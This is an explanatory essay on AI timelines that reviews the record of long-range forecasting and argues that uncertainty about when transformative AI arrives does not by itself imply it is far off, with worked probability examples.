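# Why humility about long-range forecasting does not by itself imply long AI timelines

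## Timelines, long-range forecasts and what the record shows

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Governments, companies and researchers use these estimates to decide how soon to prepare for very capable AI and how much to spend on it. Published timelines differ by decades. Many people doubt that anyone can forecast a technology so far ahead, and some of them conclude that very capable AI must be far off. Judging that inference requires a few definitions and the record of past long-range forecasts.

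### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests some markers: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it more loosely in *AI Timelines* as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future".

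Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Transformative AI could arrive later than AGI, because businesses might take a while to start using AGI, or earlier, because a system that was worse than people at some tasks could still double the pace of research.

A full timeline is a probability distribution over the dates when a stated level of AI might arrive, though people often give theirs as a single year. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster holds the following view of transformative AI (the figures are invented).

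| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2029–2031 | 18% | 28% | 6% |
| 2032–2036 | 22% | 50% | 4.4% |
| 2037–2050 | 25% | 75% | 1.8% |
| 2051–2080 | 15% | 90% | 0.5% |
| After 2080, or never | 10% | – | – |

The forecaster's median is the end of 2036, meaning she sees a 50% chance that transformative AI will arrive by then. She puts the chance at 10% by the end of 2028 and 90% by the end of 2080, so her 80% interval spans 52 years, with a one in five chance that the true date lies outside it. The most likely individual years are 2029–2031, but she thinks it 72% likely that transformative AI will arrive after 2031.

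She could therefore tell one audience that the most likely date is around 2030, another that it is as likely to come after 2036 as before, and a third that there is a one in four chance of waiting past 2050, without contradicting herself. Ord suspects that much public disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. Real forecasts are typically lopsided in this way too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, considers 2028 the most likely year but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

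Timelines are called short or long depending on how early their median date is, but the labels are of little use without years attached, because what counts as early has changed a great deal. Ord, drawing on an essay by Helen Toner, recalls that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, people with "short" timelines meant roughly 10 to 20 years, while those with "long" ones saw no sign that AGI would arrive in the next 30 years, or perhaps even this century. More recently, "short" has come to mean about five years or less, and many defenders of long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. Ord recommends a broad timeline, which gives real weight to both early and late dates, as the invented forecaster's does.

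A long-range forecast looks ten or more years ahead, the threshold used in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), an evidence review for Open Philanthropy. In the table, half of the probability falls within ten years and half falls beyond.

### Forecasting a threshold with blurred edges

None of the definitions above picks out an exact moment, so some commentators regard terms such as AGI as useless. Ord answers them with an analogy. Hikers see a mountain that rises through a layer of cloud, and they talk about what it will be like to stand inside the cloud and then above it. Hours later they notice a faint haze and cannot agree whether they are in the cloud yet. The mist thickens until they can see only a few metres, then thins, and eventually they all agree that they are above the cloud.

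Ord compares AGI to a cloud that a climbing party enters, and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to the clear air above it. No one in the party could name the minute they entered the cloud, though at some point they were plainly inside it. Thinking about the cloud beforehand still helped them prepare, because they brought ropes for poor visibility and cameras for the view. The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" become less useful as the boundary gets closer, and AI may now be at that boundary. Ord mentions a piece in *Nature* arguing that current frontier systems already count as AGI. He sets the bar somewhat higher but grants that the matter is debatable.

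How much this vagueness matters depends on how precise the forecast is. If reasonable people could place the crossing anywhere within a span of three or four years, that is a serious problem for someone who confidently names a single year, but it matters little to someone whose 80% interval covers half a century. Comparing forecasts of different events is a larger danger. A forecaster may reasonably give one date for AI that could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs and another for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

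### The record of long-range forecasts

The best-known evidence on expert forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which scored specialists' predictions about politics and economics. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", a remark that sceptics of long-range forecasting have emphasised. Muehlhauser re-examined the scores and found that accuracy declined less over time than he had assumed. The experts' stated probabilities differed from the actual frequency of events by about 15 percentage points on average for forecasts of one or two years, and by about 16 for forecasts of mostly three to five years. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from roughly 16% to 13%. Hardly any of the forecasts in the book extended to ten years, so it could not establish how accurate experts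 are at that range.

Tetlock had also collected some longer forecasts on the side, and the 25-year ones came due by 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored them. In 1988, 13 people had estimated the chance that each of a list of countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. Another 34 did so in 1997 and also judged whether various national borders would change. The researchers used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

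(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Among specialists in nuclear proliferation, forecasting error rose slowly, from 0.02 at five years to 0.03 at ten and 0.05 at 25. At 25 years they had given an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country did go nuclear and 9% to the rest. Border changes were harder to forecast. The error grew from 0.06 at five years to 0.15 at 25, and specialists did no better than other educated people. A forecaster who knew in advance how often borders would change over those 25 years, and gave that figure for every country, would have had an error of 0.17.

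Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence. They had chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, the samples were small, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. The arrival of transformative AI is also harder to compare with past events because it has never happened, so forecasters have no past frequency to start from. Karnofsky adds that no established field of experts studies when it will happen.

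Predictions about technology are more relevant to AI timelines, and two reviewers who examined them in 2022 reached opposite conclusions. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reported on a project by the firm Arb Research, which searched the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions. He had chosen them because they were famous for their stories, so their fame could not be the result of lucky forecasts. Of the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and that the scorers could settle, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. In his 1964 predictions for 2014, Asimov was right that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, but wrong that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the surface. Karnofsky considers the three writers "mediocre" as a group but not "hopeless".

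The programmer Dan Luu started instead from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found them far less accurate. He put the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7% accuracy, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%, and judged several others' predictions too vague to score. People with deep knowledge of one field did better. The software engineer Steve Yegge, writing mostly about the next five to ten years of his own industry, got about half his predictions right. However, Luu chose these more successful predictors from memory, and he acknowledges that this may have favoured people whose correct predictions he remembered.

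The two verdicts differ partly because they consider different people and partly because they mark predictions differently. Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy for himself. Luu checked a published list of his predictions, read them as written, and arrived at 7%. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, outside assessors rated 42% of his 1999 predictions about 2009 true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. The lists were not identical, but that alone hardly explains such different scores. Luu objects that Karnofsky, who relies on the outside assessors, is generous in counting "weakly true" as a success.

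A hit rate is hard to interpret in any case. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if she claimed 50% confidence and badly if she claimed 90%, and past futurists seldom gave a number. Interpreting a hit rate also requires knowing how hard the predictions were, and there is rarely a simple rival method to compare them with. A vague forecast can be good enough for planning but hard to score afterwards. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which can't be scored because nobody specified how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. He looked for a study that avoided such problems while scoring a large and varied set of forecasts ten or more years ahead, and as of 2019 he had not found one.

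The record of long-range forecasts is thin. It gives good reason to distrust confident predictions about distant dates, but weaker reason to think that nobody can ever do better than chance.

### Past expectations of AI

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, disputes the common view that the history of AI forecasting is a series of false dawns. He cites an Open Philanthropy review, *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, which dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973 and adds that later writers have commonly exaggerated the hype behind the best-known predictions of that time. After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed human-level machine intelligence as a medium-term possibility, in part because the earlier disappointment had made them wary. Excitement returned in the early 1980s, but it was mostly about expert systems, programs that were each meant to do one narrow,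 commercially useful job. On this account, researchers were over-optimistic about human-level AI in one period rather than repeatedly.

The evidence for this is also limited. The review came from Karnofsky's own organisation, and he discloses that, unlike several of the group's other reports, it was not reviewed by outsiders. His reading of the history also gives a reason to be careful with expert enthusiasm, since hopes for human-level AI were too high in the one period when they peaked. But a single episode is too little to show how often such enthusiasm misleads, or by how many years.

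Sceptics of transformative AI often appeal to this history. Karnofsky's example is the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked "how good were past thinkers at predicting the future?" If they were poor at it, and today's forecasters are no better at dating transformative AI ten, twenty or fifty years ahead, what follows about when it will arrive?

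## The inference from "nobody can know when" to "not soon"

One answer to Cowen's question is that transformative AI must be a long way off. Set out in steps, the reasoning behind that answer is:

1. Long-range forecasts about technology are unreliable.
2. The claim that transformative AI will arrive soon is a long-range forecast.
3. So the claim that it will arrive soon deserves little trust.
4. So transformative AI is probably a long way off.

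The historical record gives the first premise some support. The second is open to dispute, because a three-year forecast is not long-range by the ten-year definition. But even if both premises are true and step 3 follows from them, that gives no reason to accept step 4.

Suppose a man waiting for a bus hears from a stranger that it will come in two minutes, and then learns that the stranger was guessing. He no longer has that reason to expect the bus in two minutes, but he would need other evidence to expect a long wait, such as a timetable showing one bus an hour.

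Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. If "early" means by the end of 2036 and "late" means after that or never, then

odds of early arrival after hearing a forecast = odds before × (chance of hearing that forecast if arrival is early ÷ chance of hearing it if arrival is late)

A reader might start with a 30% chance of early arrival, or odds of 3 to 7 (the figures are again invented). She hears an expert predict early arrival and assumes that experts are three times as likely to make that prediction if it is true as if it is false. Her odds rise to 9 to 7, a chance of 56%. Then she checks the record of such predictions and decides that experts would have said the same thing either way. The ratio in the brackets falls to one, and her estimate returns to 30%.

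Distrust has cut her estimate almost in half, so humility about forecasting does count against confident claims of early arrival. But it only returns her to the 30% she started with. For the expert's prediction to lower her estimate from 30% to 5%, she would have to believe that experts predict early arrival mainly when it won't happen, and she would need to know a lot about forecasters to believe that.

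Step 4 also conflicts with step 1. "Transformative AI will not arrive before 2050" is a forecast about more than twenty years of technological progress, and anyone who distrusts long-range forecasts should distrust that one too.

### Three attempts to repair the argument

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, calls this kind of reasoning the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). People commit it when they argue that a situation is so uncertain that nobody can predict anything about it, and conclude, "Therefore, it'll be fine." Alexander writes that people applied it to AI timelines for years, while AI moved faster than most of them expected. But he mainly criticizes its use to conclude that AI will not kill everyone. He considers three extra premises that might rescue that argument, and each has a counterpart in the argument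 about timelines.

One argument for a low probability is that the base rate is low, meaning that the outcome has been rare in comparable past cases. Hardly anything threatens to kill all of humanity, the argument goes, so the chance should stay near zero without strong evidence. Alexander asks what astronomers should think if they spotted an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. No such ship has come before, so they have no base rate. They could choose a set of past cases to treat as comparable, called a reference class, but the rate would depend on their choice. For AI, Alexander says that none of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture killed humanity, which suggests a rate near 0%. He also counts, very loosely, about a dozen times that a more intelligent species emerged from an earlier human-like one and wiped it out, which suggests 100%.

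Someone arguing about dates faces the same choice. A sceptic can point out that AI has not transformed civilisation in any year since research began, while an enthusiast can point to how quickly AI has gone from poor to excellent at one task after another. If the sceptic's comparison is better, she has a real case for late arrival, but that case rests on what she knows about the past.

Another way to repair the inference is to give every possibility an equal chance, but the result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If extinction is one of a hundred ways the future could go, this method puts its chance at 1%. Astral Codex Ten responds with a list of things the aliens might want, from uranium to religious converts, and notes that a more inventive list would push the chance of death below 0.5%. With dates, the effect is extreme. Suppose the options are "by the end of 2036",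 each of the next nine decades, and "later or never". Early arrival is then one option in 11, or 9%. If the options are instead each year from 2027 to 2036 and "later or never", early arrival is ten of the 11, or 91%.

The last way to repair the inference is to give any claim without proof a probability of zero. Alexander recalls doctors who found no studies of whether the new coronavirus could spread between people and reassured the public that there was no evidence it could, although there was also no evidence that it couldn't. Whoever bears the burden of proof about AI, nobody has proved that it will transform civilisation by 2036 or that it won't. The rule would therefore give both outcomes a probability of zero, which is incoherent because their probabilities must add up to one.

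Alexander advises giving a statement 50% when totally uncertain. This advice can't be applied directly to dates, because "by 2036" and "by 2056" would both get 50%, leaving no chance of arrival in the twenty years between them. Choosing a starting probability from near-ignorance takes more care, but none of the three repairs shows that the probability should be low.

### What Cowen argued

Alexander was replying to Cowen's Marginal Revolution essay *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), which recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI. Cowen argues that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes they would bring, and that nobody today can foresee the medium- or long-term results of AI. He concludes that every specific scenario is unlikely, including the one in which AI destroys humanity. He adds that destruction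 is easier to describe than a complicated but coherent world, so people who reason about AI for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

Cowen writes mostly about what AI will do and says little about when it will arrive. When he calls extinction a "distant possibility", he means that it is improbable, since he applies "distant" to every other imaginable future too. He leans towards change coming early. He thinks AI is already ending a long period without radical technological change, and that people will have to face radical uncertainty "probably pretty soon".

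Cowen also supports AI alignment research and has funded some of it. Alexander's quotations leave this out, along with Cowen's separate reasons for pressing ahead, which include competition with China and his belief that the calm of recent decades would have ended anyway. "Therefore, it'll be fine" is an unfair summary of the essay.

Cowen is not completely agnostic, however. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is a prediction about the long-term results of a radical technology. His point about specific scenarios is sound and also applies to dates, but it does not favour late dates over early ones. Any single year is an unlikely arrival date, whether it is 2031 or 2061. The invented forecaster in the earlier table gave no period more than about 6% a year, yet those chances added up to 50% by the end of 2036.

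### "I don't see how to do it"

Experts who expect AI to arrive late often give a different reason, which is that they cannot see how anyone would build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers advanced AI lethally dangerous, argued in 2017 that this is weak evidence about the date, because researchers can be as unable to see the way forward two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before it.

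Yudkowsky argued that to know a technology is decades away, someone would need to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to find, and people rarely understand that much until the work is almost finished. Most experts are not at the front of their field, while the date depends on the few who are. Researchers also tend to judge a goal by how hard it would be with the tools they have now. Yudkowsky thought that in 2017 one computer science graduate could do in a week nearly anything the whole field of neural networks could do about five years earlier.

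His best-known example is Wilbur Wright, who in 1901 told his brother Orville that people would not fly for a very long time. The brothers flew in December 1903. Sources disagree about how long Wilbur said it would take. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* gives fifty years. The companion site to a book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares gives a thousand, in If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*

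The figure of fifty years has better support than a thousand. Wilbur himself used it in a speech in Paris in November 1908, which Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* reproduces. In another account, he remembered predicting that people would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". He was 34 in 1901, so his two versions roughly agree. The thousand years comes from Orville's later memory, according to Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, which likens the phrase to an exaggerated fishing story. All of these accounts are recollections, and someone telling an audience how wrong he once was has some reason to exaggerate.

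Whatever he said, Wilbur was pessimistic because the 1901 glider produced much less lift than the brothers had calculated, and they did not know why. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested more than 200 wing shapes in about two months, and found that the published figures they had relied on were wrong. Their next glider was about twice as efficient as any before it. Wilbur's pessimism was a reasonable response to a failure he could not explain, but the brothers found the explanation within months.

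Yudkowsky's second example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. Yudkowsky wrote that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. That figure matches the story in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked whether chain reactions were a serious prospect, Fermi replied "Nuts!", then explained that he meant a remote possibility, which he put at 10%.

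The Fermi case supports Yudkowsky's argument less than the Wright case does. Fermi was judging whether a uranium nucleus would release enough neutrons when it split, not estimating a date. He also left a one in ten chance of being wrong, and things with a 10% chance happen fairly often. Yudkowsky believed Fermi later said useful nuclear power was fifty years away, but admitted he had lost the reference.

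The third case is Ernest Rutherford, then the leading figure in nuclear physics, who spoke about splitting atoms at a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The Times, as quoted by Today in Science History, reported him as saying that anyone who expected a source of power from these transformations "is talking moonshine". Another version limits the remark to the means and knowledge available at the time. A 1939 biography, quoted in a footnote to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), attributes a much stronger claim to him, that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

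The physics blog Backreaction (2011) defends the remark on the grounds that Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by a proton beam from a new accelerator, which were hopeless as a way to produce power. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and later, while crossing a London street, realised that if some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. Nine years passed between Rutherford's speech and Fermi's working pile (Wattenberg 1993, *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*).

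Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing, but if he did say "not likely ever", he was also ruling out methods nobody had thought of yet. Anyone who calls transformative AI distant because today's techniques cannot produce it takes the same risk.

Szilard did no better at predicting the date. He had the central idea in 1933 but did not know which element to use. As he recalled, he first suspected beryllium, which looked promising only because physicists were using an incorrect published mass for helium. Someone can see that a technology is possible before almost everyone else does and still have no idea when it will arrive.

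### Surprises are easier to remember

The serious weakness of these cases as evidence is that writers chose them because the experts were so wrong. They seldom retell the story of a scientist who correctly said something was far off, although there must be many such scientists. Yudkowsky accepted that people had also said powered flight was decades away when it really was.

Nuclear fusion is the usual example of premature forecasts. MIRI mentions, right after the Wright story, that fusion power has "famously" been twenty years away for the past fifty years. Aviation had premature forecasts too. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter from January 1908, Wilbur reminded his friend that three of the brothers' rivals had predicted that aviators in France would surpass them within three months. Two years had passed, and he thought nobody there had done it yet. In the same letter he stood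 by his own forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. Ten months later he told his Paris audience that the mistake of 1901 had put him off all prediction.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay offered a model in which the forecaster makes no mistake. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one should expect to need 20 more rolls, and should still expect 20 more just before the one comes up. A technology could be like this if it depended on an insight that had the same chance of arriving each year. The model can explain a surprise like the Wrights', but it fits fusion less well. With a 5% chance of success each year, fusion would have had only about an 8% chance of failing fifty years in a row, so it seems more likely that the experts were too optimistic.

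How much weight an expert's "I don't see how to do it" should carry depends on how often experts still say it shortly before success. Suppose the reader who gives early arrival a 30% chance hears it from experts who say it 90% of the time when success is far off. If they still say it 60% of the time when success is near, her estimate should fall to 22%. If they say it only 5% of the time when success is near, her estimate should fall to about 2%. The Wright case suggests that experts do sometimes say it when success is near, but a few memorable stories cannot show whether the rate is closer to 5% or 60%. Expert bafflement is therefore some evidence for late arrival, but its strength is uncertain.

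### The same test for claims of early arrival

The argument can also be reversed to say that forecasts that AI is far off are unreliable and deserve little trust, so AI is probably near. The last step fails for the same reason as in the original argument. *If Anyone Builds It* avoids this error where it states its position directly, saying that nobody knows whether smarter-than-human AI is imminent or far away.

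Some of their evidence could still lead a reader into it. They report that "superforecasters", people with a record of winning forecasting contests, gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so that July. They also recall a 1903 New York Times article suggesting that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. The Wrights flew a little over two months later. These are good reasons to distrust confident claims that something cannot happen soon. But in both cases people expected progress too late, and a list of forecasts that expected it too early would look just as impressive. MIRI gives one such case, self-driving cars, whose rare failures took surprisingly long to fix.

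MIRI's own forecast needs the same scrutiny. Its researchers would not be surprised if artificial superintelligence arrived in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. This fairly confident forecast gets no support from MIRI's observation that experts are better at judging whether a technology is possible than when it will arrive. MIRI does not claim that it does, and instead cites the rapid improvement of AI systems, their ability to perform many tasks once thought out of reach, and the tens of billions of dollars that companies are spending on further advances. It also acknowledges that no formal method exists for turning this evidence into a year, and that nothing rules out a stall in the progress of language models. A reader could accept all of this evidence and still think that twenty years is too short a limit.

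### Who argues this way

None of the sceptics above argued from ignorance alone. Cowen was not arguing for late arrival. Rutherford relied on the measured inefficiency of proton beams, and the New York Times relied on an analogy with how long birds took to evolve. According to Yudkowsky, the heads of AI laboratories who wrote in the 2010s that AGI was decades away gave reasons drawn from their work: they did not know how to build it, and existing systems were already very hard to improve and lacked common sense.

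Yudkowsky doubted that such reasons amounted to a forecast. At one conference he listened to a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one tentatively suggested a robot that could put away clean dishes without breaking them, and another, also tentatively, suggested a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that people who struggled to name something impossible in two years could not know what would be impossible in ten.

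Someone who can't predict how AI will develop may still have good reason to think AGI is far off. A builder can be sure that a house won't be finished this month without knowing which wall will go up tomorrow. But the builder can list the work that remains, and a researcher who is confident that AGI is decades away should be able to give a similar list, which others could then examine. If she can't, she is relying on something close to the bare inference from "nobody can know when" to "not soon", perhaps without realising it.

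People may act on this inference more often than they write it down. Fermi gave a chain reaction a 10% chance, but Szilard later recalled that Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume that it would happen and take precautions.

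## How a wider distribution changes the chance of early arrival

A common reply to people who infer late arrival from ignorance is that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, it could come much later than expected or much sooner. *If Anyone Builds It* offers a version of this reply in which the next big advance might take ten years or might come tomorrow. Both possibilities fall within the ten years to the end of 2036, so this version covers only early arrival.

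Someone who becomes less sure when transformative AI will arrive should spread her probability over more dates, but that doesn't settle how much of it should go to the next ten years. Transformative AI can't arrive before today, but it can arrive any number of years from now or never, so it can miss her estimate by much more on the late side than on the early side. How widening the distribution affects the chance of early arrival depends on what she keeps fixed.

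### A curve that starts today

A bell curve is a poor fit for arrival dates because it assigns some probability to dates that have already passed. If a forecaster expects to wait 30 years, with a standard deviation of 20 years, a bell curve implies a 7% chance of arrival before today.

The lognormal distribution avoids this by applying the bell curve to the logarithm of the wait, so that errors multiply instead of adding. If her median is 30 years, then 15 years (half as long) and 60 years (twice as long) are equally far from it. The distribution needs only two numbers, the median and the log-spread, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the wait. With a log-spread of 0.5, there is about a two in three chance that the true wait is within a factor of 1.6 of the median. With a log-spread of 1 the factor is 2.7, and with 1.5 it is 4.5. The chance of arrival within a given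 number of years is

Φ( ln(years ÷ median) ÷ log-spread )

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. For ten years, a median of 30 and a log-spread of 0.5, the logarithm of one third is −1.10, dividing by 0.5 gives −2.20, and Φ(−2.20) is 1.4%.

*Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, gives one reason to expect lognormal waits. When damage grows in small steps, each in proportion to the damage so far, the time until a part fails tends to be lognormal. An AI forecast can have a similar structure if it divides the work remaining by the pace of progress. A forecaster who might be wrong by a factor of two about each could be wrong by a factor of four about the wait.

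The date of transformative AI may not follow a lognormal distribution. In an online discussion, *What's a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines?*, one participant called the lognormal "a good first guess" but thought it gave too little probability to very early and very late dates. One suggested replacement was the log-logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but more probability at the extremes. The choice matters less for a ten-year window than for a very short one. Suppose both distributions have a median of 30 years and the same 80% interval, and the lognormal has a log-spread of 1. The chance of arrival within ten years is then 14% under the lognormal and 13% under the log-logistic, while the chance within three years rises from 1.1% to 1.9%.

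The invented forecaster's distribution in the earlier table is close to lognormal. A lognormal with a median of ten years and a log-spread of 1.3 matches all of her cumulative chances to within about two percentage points. Real forecasters' distributions can be just as wide. Ord's own 80% interval in Forethought runs from 3 to 100 years, and a lognormal with a log-spread of about 1.4 has the same ratio between the ends of its 80% interval.

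### Keeping the median, the mean or the peak

The table shows the chance of arrival within ten years for four forecasters. Each becomes less certain from left to right, but each keeps a different number fixed.

| What the forecaster keeps fixed | Log-spread 0.5 | Log-spread 1 | Log-spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait of 30 years | 1% | 14% | 23% |
| Median wait of 5 years | 92% | 76% | 68% |
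| Mean wait of 30 years | 3% | 27% | 51% |
| Most likely date 3 years away | 97% | 58% | 24% |

The forecaster with a 30-year median initially gives arrival by the end of 2036 a 1% chance. As she widens her distribution to a log-spread of 1.5, that chance rises to 14% and then to 23%. The slogan is most accurate in this case, since her chance of waiting more than 90 years rises by exactly the same amount, because 10 and 90 years are each a factor of three from her median.

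The symmetry holds for ratios, but people usually think in years. With a log-spread of 1, there is a 14% chance of arrival at least 20 years before the median and a 30% chance of arrival at least 20 years after it. Saying "it could easily be twenty years either side" therefore makes early and late arrival sound closer in probability than they are.

Widening the distribution has the opposite effect for the forecaster who expects transformative AI in about five years, lowering the probability she gives to its arrival within ten years from 92% to 68%. The discussion of distribution families contains a real example of the confidence that widening corrects. One participant reasoned that the chance of AGI grows with available computing power, and illustrated the idea with a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040. Another replied that nobody knows the growth rate in such a model, and that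 averaging over a wide range of rates would be very unlikely to give 99% by 2040.

If the median stays fixed, widening a lognormal distribution moves the chance of arrival within every window towards 50%. The chance rises for windows that end before the median and falls for windows that end after it. The forecaster from the earlier table has a ten-year median, so her chance of arrival by the end of 2036 stays at 50% however much she widens her distribution. A forecaster with a median later than 2036 cannot raise her chance of arrival by then above 50% by becoming less certain unless she also moves her median.

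This happens in the third row. A few very long waits raise the mean a lot, so a forecaster who adds them must shorten the other waits to keep the mean at 30 years. If she considers ten waits equally likely and one of them is 210 years, the other nine must average ten years. In the lognormal case, her median drops from 26 years to 18 and then to just under 10 as she widens the distribution, which is why the table shows 51%. Her chance of waiting more than 90 years also rises, from under 1% to 7%.

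Humility gives no special reason to keep the mean fixed, which an advocate of short timelines would have to do to argue from this row that uncertainty strongly favours early arrival. Forecasters usually report medians. If there is any chance that transformative AI will never arrive, the mean wait is also infinite.

The last row shows the reverse. Public discussion often focuses on the most likely date, and someone who accepts that date may add uncertainty by stretching the late side of the curve without moving its peak. If the peak stays three years away, at the end of 2029, her median moves from about 4 years to 8 and then to 28, and the chance of arrival within ten years falls from 97% to 24%.

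### Why an honest forecast can stay at "twenty more"

Another way to describe uncertainty about a date is to start from the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next year if it has not happened yet. In the simplest case, this rate never changes, as with the 20-sided die that a reader of Yudkowsky's essay proposed.

A player rolls the die until it shows a one. Let E be the average number of rolls she still needs. She has to roll at least once, and 19 times out of 20 she misses and is back where she started, so

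E = 1 + (19/20) × E

which gives E = 20. The same equation applies after any number of misses, because the die has no memory. The player should therefore expect 20 more rolls at the beginning, after fifty misses, and just before the roll that shows a one. She knows in advance that her final forecast will be 19 rolls too long. She can't correct it, because nothing tells her which forecast is the final one.

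Her forecast of "twenty more" rolls is also consistent with a substantial chance of early success. She has a 40% chance of rolling a one within ten rolls, and a better than even chance within 14. The next roll, at 5%, is more likely than any later roll to produce the first success.

With AI, unlike with a die, people can see which tasks systems have mastered and how fast performance is improving, and that evidence may change their estimate of the rate. The die example shows only that a forecast can stay the same for a long time without anyone having made a mistake.

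### Uncertainty about the rate

For dates it is easier to let the hazard act continuously instead of once per roll. NIST compares such a rate to the reading on a car's speedometer, which gives the speed at this moment and may change the next. If the rate is constant, the average wait is one divided by the rate, and

chance of arrival within t years = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

If the arrival rate were known to be 1 in 30 a year, the average wait would be 30 years and the chance of arrival within ten years would be 28%. But nobody knows the rate. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* deals with the same problem for animals that might lose their stored food and lenders whose debtors might default. The right method is to calculate the result for each possible rate and weight it by the probability of that rate.

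The next table applies this method to two kinds of uncertainty and compares them with known rates.

| Belief about the rate | Average rate per year | Average wait | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1 in 30 | 1 in 30 | 30 years | 28% |
| Zero or 1 in 15, equally likely | 1 in 30 | Infinite | 24% |
| 1 in 5 or 1 in 55, equally likely | About 1 in 9 | 30 years | 52% |
| Certainly about 1 in 9 | About 1 in 9 | About 9 years | 66% |

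If uncertainty preserves the average rate, it lowers the chance of early arrival from 28% to 24%, but if it preserves the average wait, it raises the chance from 28% to 52%. That 52% is well above the chance given a known wait of 30 years and well below the chance given a known rate of 1 in 9, so the same belief can count as raising or lowering the chance, depending on the comparison.

This follows from Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends downwards, like a hill, the average of its heights at two points is lower than its height midway between them, and if it bends upwards, like a valley, the average is higher. The chance of arrival within ten years bends downwards as the rate goes up, because each increase adds less than the one before. Doubling the rate from 1 in 30 to 1 in 15 raises the chance from 28% to only 49%. Averaging that 49% with the 0% from a rate of zero gives 24%, which is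 less than the 28% at the midpoint rate of 1 in 30.

Uncertainty about the average wait usually raises the chance of arrival within ten years, because shortening the wait raises that chance more than lengthening it by the same amount lowers it. If the average wait is 30 years, the chance is 28%. Shortening the wait to 5 years raises the chance to 86%, while lengthening it to 55 years lowers the chance only to 17%. A forecaster split evenly between 5 and 55 years should therefore put the chance at 52%. The effect reverses for average waits shorter than half the ten-year window, or five years. A forecaster who is sure of a three-year average wait should put the chance at 96%, but one split evenly between one year and five should put it at 93%.

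This matters when combining expert forecasts. Suppose two experts seem equally trustworthy, and one believes the average wait is 5 years while the other believes it is 55. A reader who averages the two waits gets 30 years and concludes that there is a 28% chance of arrival by the end of 2036. Neither expert believes that, and the reader has no reason to either. She should instead average the probabilities the two experts give for arrival by that date, which gives 52%.

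The size of these effects depends on how probability is spread over the possible rates. The biologist Peter Sozou worked out a case in which the rate varies continuously and higher rates are steadily less likely. The chance that the event has still not happened after t years is then 1 ÷ (1 + average rate × t). With an average rate of 1 in 30 per year, the chance of arrival within ten years is 25%, only slightly below the 28% for a known rate, but the median wait rises from 21 years to 30.

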